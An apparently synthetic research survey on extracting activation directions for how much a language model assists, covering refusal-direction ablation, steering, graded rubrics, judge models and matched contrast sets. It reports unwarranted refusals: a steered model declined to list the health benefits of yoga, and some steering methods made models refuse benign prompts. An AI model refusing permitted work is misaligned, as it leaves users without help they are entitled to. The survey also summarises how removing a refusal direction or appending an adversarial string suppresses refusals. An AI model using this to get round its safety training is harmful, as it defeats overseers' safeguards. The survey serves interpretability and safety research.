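# Extracting directions for degree of assistance from language model activations: contrast sets, graded scores and tests of what they measure

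## Directions in activation space and what harmful-versus-harmless pairs measure

A direction for degree of assistance is a line through a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, that tracks how much of what a user asked for the model supplies, from none to all. Interpretability researchers already find a simpler direction, for refusal, by comparing a model's activations on harmful requests with its activations on harmless ones. That comparison uses only two categories, but responses to a risky request can also fall between refusal and full assistance.

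When a user asks how thieves get into locked cars, a model can decline in one line (a bare refusal) or decline and add a reason or a safe alternative (an explained refusal). It can also describe the commonly known methods in general terms and explain how owners guard against them. This is a safe completion, a response that helps as far as safety allows, with or without an explicit refusal. The model can also give some of the detail the user wanted (partial compliance) or all of it (full compliance). The middle of this range matters more since OpenAI trained GPT-5 toward safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this training, which scores the model's output instead of classifying the prompt.

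### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates them, using attention to copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

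*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of how activations change from layer to layer. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back into it, so the stream at a given token is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself, and researchers look instead for directions, which combine many coordinates.

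The software around a chat model wraps the user's request in a template, and a few template tokens after the request mark where the reply should begin. At those tokens, attention can bring in information from the entire request, and the model has not yet written any of its answer. Most work on refusal takes its activations from these positions.

### Directions, projections and steering

The idea that a property such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds for some properties and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many positive findings, but also cases such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The survey argues that a claim that a property is linear is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition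 of the property and dataset. Its clearest example is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers recovered whether a stone was black or white from the model's activations with only 62–75% accuracy. Classifiers that instead distinguished "mine" from "yours" reached 99% on the same activations. Whether degree of assistance has a direction may depend just as heavily on how one defines it.

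The most common way to compute a direction is the difference in means. Take two groups of texts, $A$ and $B$, fix a layer and a token position, and write $x(p)$ for the activation the model produces there on text $p$. The direction is the average activation over one group minus the average over the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B} x(q)$$

Dividing $r$ by its own length gives a vector $\hat r$ of length one. The projection of an activation onto the direction is then a single number, the dot product $x \cdot \hat r$, and it measures how much of the activation lies that way. Removing the projection means subtracting exactly that amount, so that nothing along the direction remains and everything at right angles to it stays put:

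$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Steering goes the other way and adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates text. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, write it in its simplest form, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, r$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes activations toward group $A$, a negative one toward group $B$. The model's trained parameters do not change.

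Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the average activation is $(3, 1)$ for group $A$ and $(1, 1)$ for group $B$. The difference in means is $(2, 0)$, so the direction lies along the horizontal axis. A new activation at $(2.5, 4)$ has projection 2.5. Removing the projection gives $(0, 4)$, while steering with strength 0.5 adds half the difference in means and gives $(3.5, 4)$. The arithmetic is the same for a real model's activations, which have thousands of coordinates.

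Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical reason to use the difference in means. If each negative example has a positive partner, the mean of their differences is the single vector that, when added to every negative activation, minimizes the average squared distance to the partners. This holds for the same reason that the mean is the best single guess for a set of numbers under squared error. Their experiments mostly support this choice. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the mean difference gave 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier's weights and 64% for the axis of greatest variation among the differences.

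The theorem shows only that the mean difference is the best constant shift from one group onto the other, in whatever respects the two groups differ. It does not identify which of those differences the researcher meant to capture, and Im and Li stress that the result depends on the dataset. It also does not guarantee that the shift works on every text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that steering can work on average but do nothing or backfire on some samples, and that high strengths can degrade the quality of the text.

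### The 2024 refusal direction

Most current work on refusal directions starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from safety-testing datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every template token after the instruction. For a model with 32 layers and five such tokens, this gives 160 candidate directions.

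They then kept one candidate per model, chosen by its effect on refusal on a separate set of prompts. Adding the candidate had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing its projection had to make the model less likely to refuse harmful ones, without otherwise changing much. To save time, they measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with a token typical of its refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of reading full responses.

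In every model, a single direction was enough to increase or reduce refusal. This is strong evidence that the vector has a causal effect on refusal, but much weaker evidence about what the vector represents. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous, so the direction may affect more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional description and allow that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger", or may have no simple interpretation.

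This method is still in use. Cheng and colleagues draw on the same prompt collections for newer models, including Qwen 3 8B, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts 450 harmful prompts with 450 from Alpaca. The method may be adequate for moving a model between refusing and not refusing, but its labels are poorly suited to measuring how much a response helps.

### What the labels leave out

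The labels "harmful" and "harmless" describe the prompt, not whether the model refuses it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separate the two when they evaluate steering, sorting prompts into four pools by whether the prompt is harmful or benign and whether the model refuses or answers. Unmodified models produce enough cases to fill a test set with 50 prompts from each pool. The 2024 procedure uses only two of these pools to choose and test a direction, because Arditi and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse and harmless prompts that it seemed likely to refuse. This filtering is a sensible way to get a clean signal, but it makes harm and refusal vary together in the data, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

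The harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic. Arditi and colleagues print a random sample of each. The harmful sample includes requests about break-ins, phishing, computer viruses and cheating in online exams. The harmless sample includes requests to parse the sentence "John loves to swim", name two benefits of college and write a Memorial Day speech. A reader who knew nothing about safety could separate the two samples by topic alone.

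A little algebra shows what this does to the direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is the sum of a common part $c$ and three contributions, one each for a criminal topic, for the model's judgment of harm and for its tendency to refuse:

$$x = c + t\,u_{\text{topic}} + h\,u_{\text{harm}} + f\,u_{\text{refusal}}$$

The difference in means is then

$$r = \Delta t\,u_{\text{topic}} + \Delta h\,u_{\text{harm}} + \Delta f\,u_{\text{refusal}}$$

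where each $\Delta$ is the gap between the two groups' averages on that quantity. With harmful-versus-harmless prompts all three gaps are large, so $r$ is a blend. More prompts of the same kind would make the estimate less noisy and leave the blend as it was. To isolate $u_{\text{refusal}}$ one needs groups for which $\Delta t$ and $\Delta h$ are close to zero. Real activations need not add up this neatly, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the same general point: other factors that occur together with the target in the dataset may contaminate a direction, even where the target itself is linear.

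Choosing the candidate with the best effect on refusal rules out vectors that carry only topic, since adding those should not make a model decline a question about yoga. But the chosen vector might still work by raising the model's estimate of harm, which then leads to refusal. Two studies make this plausible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a distinct harmfulness direction that also produces refusals when they steer along it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in a causal test on a single model that the refusal decision depends on a narrow signal of harm.

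Some evidence suggests that the 2024 direction follows the model's behaviour and not just the prompt. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that a small Qwen model refused and appended a string of characters known to stop it from refusing. The requests were still as harmful, but the activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level seen for harmless prompts. A random string of the same length had no such effect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the test covered only one string on one model. The string also drew the model's attention away from the harmful words, so less information about harm may have reached the position where the researchers measured the activations.

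Even a perfect separation of refusal from harm would not measure degrees of assistance. Suppose a share $p$ of the harmful prompts lead to bare refusals and the rest to safe completions. The average for the harmful group is then $p\,m_{\text{bare}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{safe}}$, where the two $m$'s are the average activations before each kind of response. The method subtracts the harmless average from this average. It never compares $m_{\text{bare}}$ with $m_{\text{safe}}$, so it does not determine where safe completions fall relative to refusal and compliance. They could have the same projection onto the direction as bare refusals, and the procedure would look just as successful.

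The scoring of responses has a similar limitation. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains any of a dozen stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A one-line refusal therefore gets the same score as a refusal followed by a page of useful safe advice. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat explained why it is round, which counts as no refusal. In another, a model opened with a stock refusal and then outlined the harmful plan it had just declined to give. To catch such cases, Arditi and colleagues add a second score from a classifier that marks each response as safe or unsafe. This helps, but both scores are yes-or-no, and neither records how much of the request the response fulfilled or the manner of a refusal. The manner may matter too, since Joad and colleagues find several distinct refusal directions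 that differ mainly in how the model refuses.

Researchers can still use the difference in means, but they need different data. They can build the contrast set from different responses to the same request, so that the request's topic and harmfulness are the same on both sides. Steering datasets of the kind Im and Li analyse already pair, for each prompt, a response that shows the wanted behaviour with one that shows its opposite. Researchers can also have a person or a judge model rate each response on a scale, instead of sorting responses into two groups, and look for the direction along which activations vary with the rating. Because a more helpful response may also be longer, warmer or more dangerous, they can label several attributes and estimate a separate direction for each.

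## Deciding what counts as more or less assistance

Whether researchers sort responses into groups or rate each one on a scale, someone has to decide how much each response helped. A direction can be no better than those decisions. Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one of responses that helped and one of responses that did not, and a random share $e$ of each ends up in the wrong group. The difference in means becomes

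$$r = (1-2e)\,(m_{\text{help}} - m_{\text{none}})$$

where the $m$'s are the true average activations. As long as $e$ is below one half, this vector is shorter than the true difference but points the same way.

Consistent mistakes change where the direction points. Suppose a share $s$ of the "helped" group consists of empty promises, such as "Sure, here is a guide" with nothing after it. The difference is then

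$$r = (m_{\text{help}} - m_{\text{none}}) + s\,(m_{\text{empty}} - m_{\text{help}})$$

The extra term represents whatever separates an empty promise from real help. Like the topic and harm mixed into the 2024 refusal direction, it does not shrink with more data. The choice of scale and of who applies it therefore matters a good deal.

### Naming kinds of response

One option is to name the kinds of response and assign each response to one of them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, used five kinds in a user study:

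- direct refusal: a short decline with no elaboration (a bare refusal)
- explanation-based refusal: a decline that gives the reason
- redirection: a decline that offers related, safer information instead
- partial compliance: general information, deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement of refusal
- full compliance: a complete and specific answer

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight answers that GPT-4o had written in advance. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a benign or malicious motive for the participant to imagine. The match between an answer and the participant's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor, while the imagined motive explained almost none. Every kind of refusal lowered ratings relative to full compliance. Direct refusal lowered them most, and partial compliance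 lowered them less than half as much on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction. Participants were playing a role and reacting to single answers, and the researchers could not check that they kept to the role.

The ratings do not rank the five kinds by assistance, though. Participants liked explanations slightly better than redirections, even though a redirection gives users something they can use and an explanation may not. Partial compliance also differs in wording from the three explicit refusals, because by definition it does not state a refusal. A contrast between direct refusals and partially compliant answers would therefore reflect phrases like "I can't" as well as any difference in help.

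*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) does more to keep content and wording apart. Its taxonomy labels each response in up to three layers. The first is whether the response delivers all, part or none of the requested output, so a response that announces a refusal and then answers anyway counts as compliance. The second, for non-compliant responses, is the rationale, which may be missing or may appeal to the model's abilities, its policies or ethics. The third is the manner of the refusal, which covers whether it is explicit or implicit and which of eleven features it has, such as an apology or a negative judgment of the request. Offering an alternative and actually supplying one count as separate features.

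Li and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 16 models and 200 harmful prompts. Models did not comply in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partially in 4%. Among the non-compliant responses, 55% offered an alternative and 39% supplied one. The label "non-compliance" alone hides these differences in help, as does a count of refusal phrases. The finer labels record whether a response supplied an alternative, but not how good it was.

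Refusal wording changed quickly in the same data. More than 90% of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024 contained an apology, compared with 0–4% by early 2026. A list of stock phrases that caught most refusals in 2024 may miss many from newer models.

### Continuous harm scores

Other researchers give each response a number instead of a category. StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), provides instructions for a judge model to score responses. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces these instructions. The judge decides whether the response refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. The final score runs from 0 to 1. Outside creative writing, disclaimers and warnings don't affect the score. A response with nothing specific to the request counts as a refusal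 and gets 0.

This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it barely distinguishes between safe responses. A bare refusal, a refusal with a page of good advice and a very general safe answer can all score 0, and these are the responses that a direction for degree of assistance most needs to separate.

### Safe-completion training as a graded target

OpenAI's safe-completion training uses a graded score that does reward differences among safe responses. Yuan and colleagues compute the reward for response $i$ as

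$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 if the response fully respects the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a minor or borderline one. The penalty therefore grows with the severity of the unsafe output. Helpfulness can be direct, meaning that the response does what the user asked, or indirect, meaning that it offers constructive alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. A response gets a high $h_i$ if it does well on either.

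Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on a dual-use request, one that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. A complete but dangerous answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0, and a bare refusal $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A general outline with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.6. Adding detail that slightly breaks the policy might raise $h$ to 0.8 but lower $s$ to 0.5, reducing the reward to 0.4. The model gets the most reward by helping as much as it can without breaking the policy. Under refusal training, by contrast, the reward depends on whether the model correctly refused.

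The cleanest test of the method compares two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, designed to differ only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and used a reasoning model to grade the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Its safe responses also scored higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4, by more than one point on malicious prompts and by a small but statistically significant amount on benign and dual-use ones. The helpfulness averages exclude responses graded unsafe, so the two versions' averages come from somewhat different sets of responses.

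Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy, and they broadly agreed with the automatic grader. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

Yuan and colleagues also graded how harmful the unsafe responses were, on a four-level scale that combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood. On biology prompts, o3, which had refusal training, had moderate or high harm in 42.7% of its unsafe responses, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The models differ in many other ways, so the training method may account for only part of the gap.

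The reward would still be a poor label for extracting a direction. In the invented example, a bare refusal and a complete dangerous answer get nearly the same reward (0.1 and 0), although they are at opposite ends of the scale of assistance. The two factors $h$ and $s$ are more useful as separate labels.

### Three meanings of "partial compliance"

Existing scales disagree most about the middle of the range. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in sets of three that pose the same kind of task for different target proteins: a benign human protein, a borderline one from a dangerous pathogen, and a dual-use one such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Every model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of three judge models usually classified the answers as compliance, partial compliance,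 indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive.

Nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts, counting both direct and indirect refusals, and partially complied with 10% or more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partially complied in 64% of its dual-use responses and refused in 17%. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt but partially complied in 36% of responses. The refusal rate alone would not distinguish these models from ones that fully comply, such as Amazon Nova Pro, which also refused very rarely but complied in full 96% of the time.

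It is much less clear whether the partial answers were safe. Weidener and colleagues define partial compliance as addressing the task while leaving out substantive elements, with explicit hedges or caveats. They acknowledge that the label covers everything from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection toward related but harmless information. Of these two, only the full protocol could help someone cause serious harm. The judges recorded a safety-related reason for the hedging in 32% of the nine models' 540 partially compliant answers. This shows that some answers acknowledged a risk, but it doesn't show what information they then supplied. Weidener and colleagues leave that question to a future study of the responses' content.

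Zheng and colleagues use "partially compliant" narrowly, for answers that contain neither actionable detail nor an explicit refusal. In RefusalBench, such answers carry explicit caveats. Li and colleagues use the term for any response that delivers a recognizable part of the requested output, regardless of safety or tone. Anyone who merged the three datasets under one label would be averaging activations from quite different behaviors.

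Judges can agree perfectly that two answers are both "partial" when one is dangerous and the other is not, so even agreement as high as that of the RefusalBench judges would not reveal the problem. Their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.887 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

### Assistance and harm as separate scales

The remedy is to rate every response separately for how much it helps and how much harm it could do. Yuan and colleagues' rubrics provide a scale for each. On their helpfulness scale, 1 means no value, as in a bare refusal, and 2 means safety education or general guidance that does not directly help with the task. A response gets 3 if it partly addresses the request or offers concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal, and 4 if it fully addresses the request. The levels on their harm scale are negligible, low, moderate and high.

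Suppose a user asks how to get into an online account without the password. The user might be a locked-out owner or a thief. The table gives plausible ratings for five responses. It applies the helpfulness scale to unsafe responses too, which Yuan and colleagues did not do.

| Response | Helpfulness (1–4) | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal: declines in one line | 1 | Negligible |
| Explained refusal: says that ownership is impossible to verify and gives general advice on account security | 2 | Negligible |
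| Safe completion: outlines official recovery and the proof of ownership that providers usually want | 3 | Negligible |
| Partial compliance: gives some working steps for bypassing the login, with a warning | 3 | Moderate |
| Full compliance: gives a complete method for bypassing the login | 4 | High |

The safe completion and the partially compliant answer are equally helpful on this scale, but only the partially compliant answer is dangerous. Without such pairs, helpfulness and harm would rise together through most of the data, as harm and refusal do in the 2024 prompts. Harmless requests also separate the two, because a model can refuse them, half-answer them or answer them fully while the potential harm stays negligible. HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response on several attributes, follows the same principle.

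Level 3 of the helpfulness scale also groups responses that supply part of what the user asked for with responses that supply a good alternative but none of the requested content. A researcher who wants to measure degree of assistance in the strict sense should record these separately, much as Li and colleagues label requested output and alternatives in different layers.

### How far to trust judge models

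Few research groups can afford to have people rate thousands of responses, so most use a judge model. To test such judges, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 3,500 prompt-response pairs. Each harmful prompt has four harmful responses, three safe ones, three irrelevant ones and two useless ones. One useless response repeats the prompt, and the other opens with a phrase like "Sure, here is" but provides nothing.

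A judge gets half credit for a prompt if it scores all four harmful responses above all the safe ones. It gets full credit if it also scores them above the irrelevant and useless responses, and three-quarters credit if the lowest harmful score ties with the highest score among the irrelevant and useless ones. The test is strict because a single misplaced response can lose the credit.

Prompted judge models separated harmful responses from each type of safe response on more than 93% of prompts. But the best of them, GPT-4o with the StrongREJECT instructions, scored only 0.750 overall. The best existing classifier trained to detect harm scored 0.613, and methods that search for refusal phrases scored close to zero.

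Responses that promised help but gave none were the hardest to score. Another set of instructions, from JailbreakBench, explicitly tells the judge to treat an affirmative answer without harmful content as safe. With these instructions, GPT-4o still gave such answers an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. A response that promised a guide to stealing a neighbor's puppy but didn't include one scored 1.0, while a response that described actual methods scored 0.667. A direction fitted to these scores would partly track whether a response opens eagerly.

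The wording of the rubric also made a large difference. On a five-level rubric whose levels barely cover relevance or usefulness, GPT-4o gave repetitions of the prompt an average of 4.66, but gave only 4.01 to one set of harmful responses that began with a refusal and then complied. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, with instructions for treating irrelevant content and disclaimers, the harmful responses scored higher than the repetitions.

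The best existing method simply measures what share of the words in a reference harmful answer also appear in the response, and it scored 0.823. It may do well partly because a one-line promise contains too few words to match much of a long reference. If so, it would probably also favor long responses over short ones that help just as much. It also needs a reference answer for every prompt. Yang and colleagues used its scores and some human labels to fine-tune a small judge model on 300 examples, and the judge scored 0.896.

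These results concern how well judges tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The benchmark does not test whether a judge can rank partial compliance below full compliance, or rank several safe responses by how much they help. A judge that does well on it could still be unreliable in the middle of the assistance scale.

### Rules for a usable rubric

Each level needs an anchor, meaning a description of what the response contains, preferably with an example. Two people can check whether a response "names the general stages but gives none of the settings the user asked for", whereas "somewhat helpful" leaves too much to the rater. The instructions should tell raters to score what the response delivers rather than what it promises, and to ignore disclaimers when scoring content. They should also explain how to score empty promises, repetitions of the prompt and irrelevant answers. Planting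 a few of these among the responses would show whether the judge gives them too much credit. Responses that an external filter blocked should not count as refusals by the model, because the model's activations may have had nothing to do with the block.

Two raters should then score the same sample independently, with at least one of them a person if a judge model will rate the rest. The usual agreement figure for categories is Cohen's kappa,

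$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when one category dominates. If both raters call 77% of responses non-compliant and the rest compliant, they will agree about 65% of the time by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of about 0.86. For ordered levels, a weighted version or Krippendorff's alpha is better, since confusing levels 1 and 4 is worse than confusing 3 and 4. Weidener and colleagues cite 0.667 as the minimum alpha for even tentative conclusions.

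Overall agreement can be high even when agreement on the middle levels is poor. Li and colleagues' judge model, GPT-5.5, reached a kappa of 0.857 against human labels for full, partial and non-compliance. But only 23 of the 100 test responses complied at all, so the figure is weak evidence about the boundary between partial and full compliance. On whether a refusal supplied an alternative, kappa was only 0.605. A better test would include similar numbers of responses at every level and report agreement separately for each level.

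Researchers should record the length of every response with its scores, so that they can check whether a direction tracks length instead of assistance.

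## Building contrast sets that hold the request fixed

The usual refusal direction comes from two groups of prompts that differ in topic, harm and whether the model refuses. A contrast set for degree of assistance should differ in assistance and in as little else as possible. Researchers can get closer to this by choosing prompts so that both groups are harmful or both get an answer. They can also keep the request fixed and change only the response. The table compares five contrasts, starting with the usual one.

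| Contrast | What it holds roughly constant | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts against harmless prompts | The format, a short instruction | Harm, topic, refusal, assistance, length of the reply |
| Harmful prompts the model refuses against harmful prompts it answers | The label "harmful" | Refusal, assistance and length, plus any difference in topic, severity or phrasing between the requests |
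| Harmful prompts the model answers against benign prompts it answers | The fact that the model answers | Harm of the request, topic, danger of the answer |
| Full compliance against safe completion for the same request | The request, with its topic, harm and wording | Assistance, danger of the answer, length, cautious phrasing |
| Explained refusal against bare refusal for the same request | The request and the decision to refuse | Reasons, alternatives, length, tone |

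Researchers still use the harmful-versus-harmless contrast, as in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), perhaps partly because most studies don't need a finer one. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that studies typically check whether a model complies, not how good its response is.

Matching the prompts more closely removes some of the problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired prompts that a model should refuse with minimally edited versions that it should answer. For example, a request for someone's phone number might name a sensitive target in one version and a harmless one in the other. The researchers kept only the 213 sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended. Topic and wording barely differ within a pair, but harm and refusal still change together, because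 the edit gets the model to answer by removing the harm.

The same dataset includes requests that models decline because they cannot know the answer, such as questions about fictional people. These also have answerable versions, and contrasting the two gives a second refusal direction. Son and colleagues compared the two refusal directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. At the layer where the directions were most similar, the cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Much of the safety-refusal direction may therefore reflect declining in general rather than harm. But both kinds of refusal also withhold assistance, so the comparison can't separate declining from not helping.

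### AdaSteer's two contrasts

AdaSteer is a jailbreak defence that adjusts the steering strength to each prompt, and it uses the second and third contrasts in the table. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, took harmful requests from several safety-testing datasets and sorted them by whether the model refused or answered. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed a rejection direction:

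$$d_{\text{reject}} = \mu_{\text{refused harmful}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}$$

Each $\mu$ is the mean activation over a group of prompts. For harm, they compared the harmful requests that the model answered with benign ones that it answered:

$$d_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{answered benign}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}$$

Despite its name, this "harmfulness direction" points toward benign requests. The benign prompts come from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests for unnecessary refusals, so they probably resemble harmful prompts more than Alpaca's do.

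AdaSteer measures where a new prompt lies along each of two directions and uses those positions to set the steering strengths. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average rate of successful defence against seven kinds of attack from 38% to 92%, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model fully answered from 94% to 98%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, defence improved by a similar amount, but the share of harmless prompts fully answered fell from 95% to 91%.

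These results suggest that the two measurements help to decide how hard to steer. They don't show that adding the harm direction itself has a separate effect. AdaSteer steers only with the part of $d_{\text{harm}}$ that lies along $d_{\text{reject}}$:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = d_{\text{reject}}\,d_{\text{reject}}^{\top}\,d_{\text{harm}}$$

Whatever the two strengths are, the activation moves along a single line.

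Both contrasts also have weaknesses as measures of assistance. The harmful requests that a safety-trained model answers are unlikely to be a random sample. They may be milder or more ambiguous than the ones it refuses, in which case $d_{\text{reject}}$ still partly reflects harm. The label "answered" could also include both a cautious outline and a complete set of instructions. In the harm contrast, the two groups can differ in topic and wording as well as harm.

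In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) generated ten benign prompts for each harmful one, five with the same structure and five that reuse its key terms. They tested AdaSteer and three other steering methods, and found that methods that strongly suppressed harmful variants could still make models refuse many of the benign prompts. Using such prompts as the benign group in a contrast set would make it less likely that differences in wording are mistaken for differences in harm.

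### A worked example

Suppose, for simplicity, that activations have three coordinates: how harmful the request is, how much assistance the response gives and how long the response is.

| Case | Request harm | Assistance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answered | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Harmful request, bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Harmful request, safe completion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Harmful request, full compliance | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

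The usual contrast subtracts the harmless answer from the bare refusal and gives $(1, -1, -0.7)$. All three coordinates contribute, and harm has as much weight as assistance. After dividing by the vector's length, the projections are 0.59 for the bare refusal, 0.05 for the safe completion, −0.35 for full compliance and −0.99 for the harmless answer. The three responses to the harmful request are in the right order, but full compliance is further from the harmless answer than from the safe completion, even though full compliance and the harmless answer both supply everything the user asked for. A researcher who used this projection to measure assistance would conclude that the model helps much more with the harmless request.

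AdaSteer's rejection contrast, with full compliance as the answered group, gives $(0, -1, -0.7)$, so the harm difference cancels but the length difference remains. If the answered requests were milder, with an average harm of 0.7, it would give $(0.3, -1, -0.7)$. The harm contrast gives $(-1, 0, 0)$, which has no assistance component.

Now keep the request fixed. Full compliance minus the safe completion is $(0, 0.5, 0.2)$, and the safe completion minus the bare refusal is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$. Request harm cancels exactly in both. Their cosine similarity is

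$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.2^2}\;\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.92$$

Despite this apparent agreement, the safe-minus-bare direction has a much larger length component, which matters for unusual responses. For example, a wordy refusal that offers nothing, $(1, 0, 0.8)$, projects to 0.57 along this direction, while a terse safe completion, $(1, 0.5, 0.1)$, projects to 0.42, which is the wrong order. Along the compliance-minus-safe direction, they project to 0.30 and 0.50, which is the right order. Including longer refusals and shorter answers in the contrast set would reduce the length component, and a later check can measure what remains.

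The three coordinates also leave out the danger of the response itself, although full compliance with a harmful request is dangerous and a safe completion is not. A fourth coordinate for danger, equal to 1 for full compliance and 0 for the other three cases, changes compliance minus safe completion to $(0, 0.5, 0.2, 1)$, which is mostly danger. Its cosine with the safe-minus-bare direction falls from 0.92 to about 0.44.

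Even with perfectly matched requests, a direction extracted from full compliance and safe completions could track dangerous content more than assistance. A useful comparison would be a direction extracted from full and partial answers to the same harmless requests, which contain almost no dangerous content. If the two directions differed greatly, dangerous content would be an obvious possible cause.

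### The closest existing dataset

Searches of arXiv in 2026 found no study that extracts a direction by contrasting full compliance with safe completions to the same requests. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) comes closest. Morise gave 5,002 mostly harmful prompts to a version of Mistral 24B with relatively little safety training. He used one system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) to get unsafe responses and another to get safe ones. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety. A response counted as unsafe if its lowest score was 0 or 1, and as safe if that score was at least 4. This left 3,958 prompts, each with two unsafe and two safe responses.

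The responses on both sides answer the same request and come from the same model. But the filter selects for safety regardless of helpfulness, so a bare refusal qualifies as easily as a useful safe completion. The safe responses seem to include both refusals and redirections. Morise lists text fragments that strongly activated the features chosen for steering, and those from the safe side include "I cannot provide a" and "could discuss broader topics".

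Morise then steered Llama 3.1 8B toward the safe side on 100 jailbreak prompts, and the average harmlessness score rose from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5. But in Morise's one printed example, about insider trading, the steered model gave a bare refusal. One example can't establish how often this happened, but it fits the concern that a direction built from a mixed safe group pushes the model toward refusal. Before computing the direction, a researcher could rate Morise's safe responses for helpfulness and keep only those that supply something useful.

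### Harm and refusal at different token positions

Token position can change what a direction represents, even with the same prompts. In three chat models, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who reported separate harmfulness and refusal directions, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token before the model's reply.

Removing the template tokens after the instruction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 85% for Llama 2 7B, and from 98% to 81% for Qwen 2 7B. The models received the whole request either way, so the template tokens seem to affect whether a model refuses.

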